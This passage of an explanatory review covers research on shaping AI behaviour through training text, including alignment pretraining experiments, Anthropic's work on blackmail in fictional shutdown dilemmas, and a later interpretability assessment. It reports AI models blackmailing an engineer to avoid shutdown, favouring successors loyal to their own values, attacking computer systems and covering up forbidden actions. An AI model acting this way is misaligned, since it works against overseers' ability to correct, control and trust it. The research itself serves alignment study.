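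The method depends on the developer's control of the model. The researchers assumed that a company would mix about 30 of its own examples into a customer's fine-tuning data and prompt the model to begin each answer with a judgement. With these measures, the model answered 7% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmful examples, compared with 79.5% without them. The method therefore gives an open-weight model little lasting protection, whereas the protection from removing hazardous subjects from the training text withstood much more fine-tuning.

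### Documents about badly and well-behaved AIs

A model's training text also includes descriptions of AI systems, many of which show machines that deceive or attack people. If a model learns from these how an AI behaves, it may behave the same way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters.

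They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in midtraining. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, a blocklist removed most pages about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. These pages made up 9.3% of the pretraining documents. Two more models were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, including news stories, research papers and science fiction. One model's synthetic documents described AIs that behaved badly in a high-stakes situation, and the other's described AIs that behaved well and had reasons for it.

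The test had 4,174 scenarios in which an AI assistant chooses between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to its own values or to those its developers specified. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources, but none for the 1,503 drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the base models made the bad choice.

| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
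|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than deleting bad ones, and it worked just as well for scenarios without matching documents. A partial explanation is that web text seldom describes an AI assistant facing such a decision, so adding 1% more text could easily supply more examples than occur naturally. Deleting the bad examples leaves the model with hardly any to imitate.

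By the same argument, though, the documents about badly behaved AIs should have had an equally large effect, and they did not. Guessing would produce 50% bad choices. The ordinary model was close to that rate, and the one trained on bad examples did no worse than guessing. The experiment gives strong evidence that good examples can improve a model's choices, but much weaker evidence that stories about evil machines make a model prefer evil actions.

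### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice in 34% of the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. That model kept its advantage after post-training, although it became slightly worse in some settings.

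The model trained on bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents clearly. Other researchers gave the same explanation for their results with unlabelled 4chan posts. But when Tice and colleagues added bad examples only towards the end of base training, the harm lasted through post-training.

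Good examples also worked when they were added late. In one version, the researchers trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. After post-training, this model made the bad choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had good examples throughout, which had trained on about ten times as many synthetic tokens. A developer could therefore try different documents without repeating all of pretraining.

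The good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so part of this loss may be due to chance. The post-training mainly targeted toxic text and dangerous requests, not deception or the pursuit of power, and training aimed at those risks might have reduced the gap between the models. The good examples also did not stop later fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe data from making a model misbehave more widely. Choosing between two written options is also very different from what an AI agent does over hours of work.

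### Stories and ethical advice for Claude

Anthropic has tested similar documents on much more capable models, but only after pretraining. In 2025 its researchers found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models behind them.

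They conclude that the main cause was a gap in the safety part of post-training, which was almost entirely chat and hardly covered tool use. In unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining and continued the prompt as if it were a dramatic story about an AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

The researchers therefore trained a base model on synthetic documents before teaching it to chat. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Others were stories about AIs that follow it. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. This resembles the late version of Tice and colleagues' experiment,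 but with a stronger model and a more realistic test.

Example conversations gave larger reductions. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged across three tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the AI's values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this text it fell to about 1%.

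Kutasov and colleagues obtained the same result with 3 million tokens, less than a twenty-fifth as much text, by using different conversations, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The result depended on the quality of the advice. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit, whereas training on scenarios like the test had improved the test score without improving other results as much.

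Training on both documents and conversations may work better than training on either alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were meant to have, then fine-tuned them. Models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents they had trained on.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

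In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the calculations inside models, gave a less hopeful assessment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) states that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

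The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that the most obvious kind of training fixed little beyond the test it resembled. Their better methods carried over to other tests, but those tests were still artificial, and the models were older. Lindsey is judging alignment training in general, including its effect on models that do long and varied work. That judgement deserves more weight than a low blackmail rate in deciding how far to trust a current model. The experiments are more useful for choosing what to train on next, because they compare methods under the same conditions.

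Good test results are also becoming harder to interpret. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model trained on text that explains why an action is right may learn to write good explanations, but researchers can rely less on them to find out how it reached a decision. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to detect misbehaviour from a model's internal activations.
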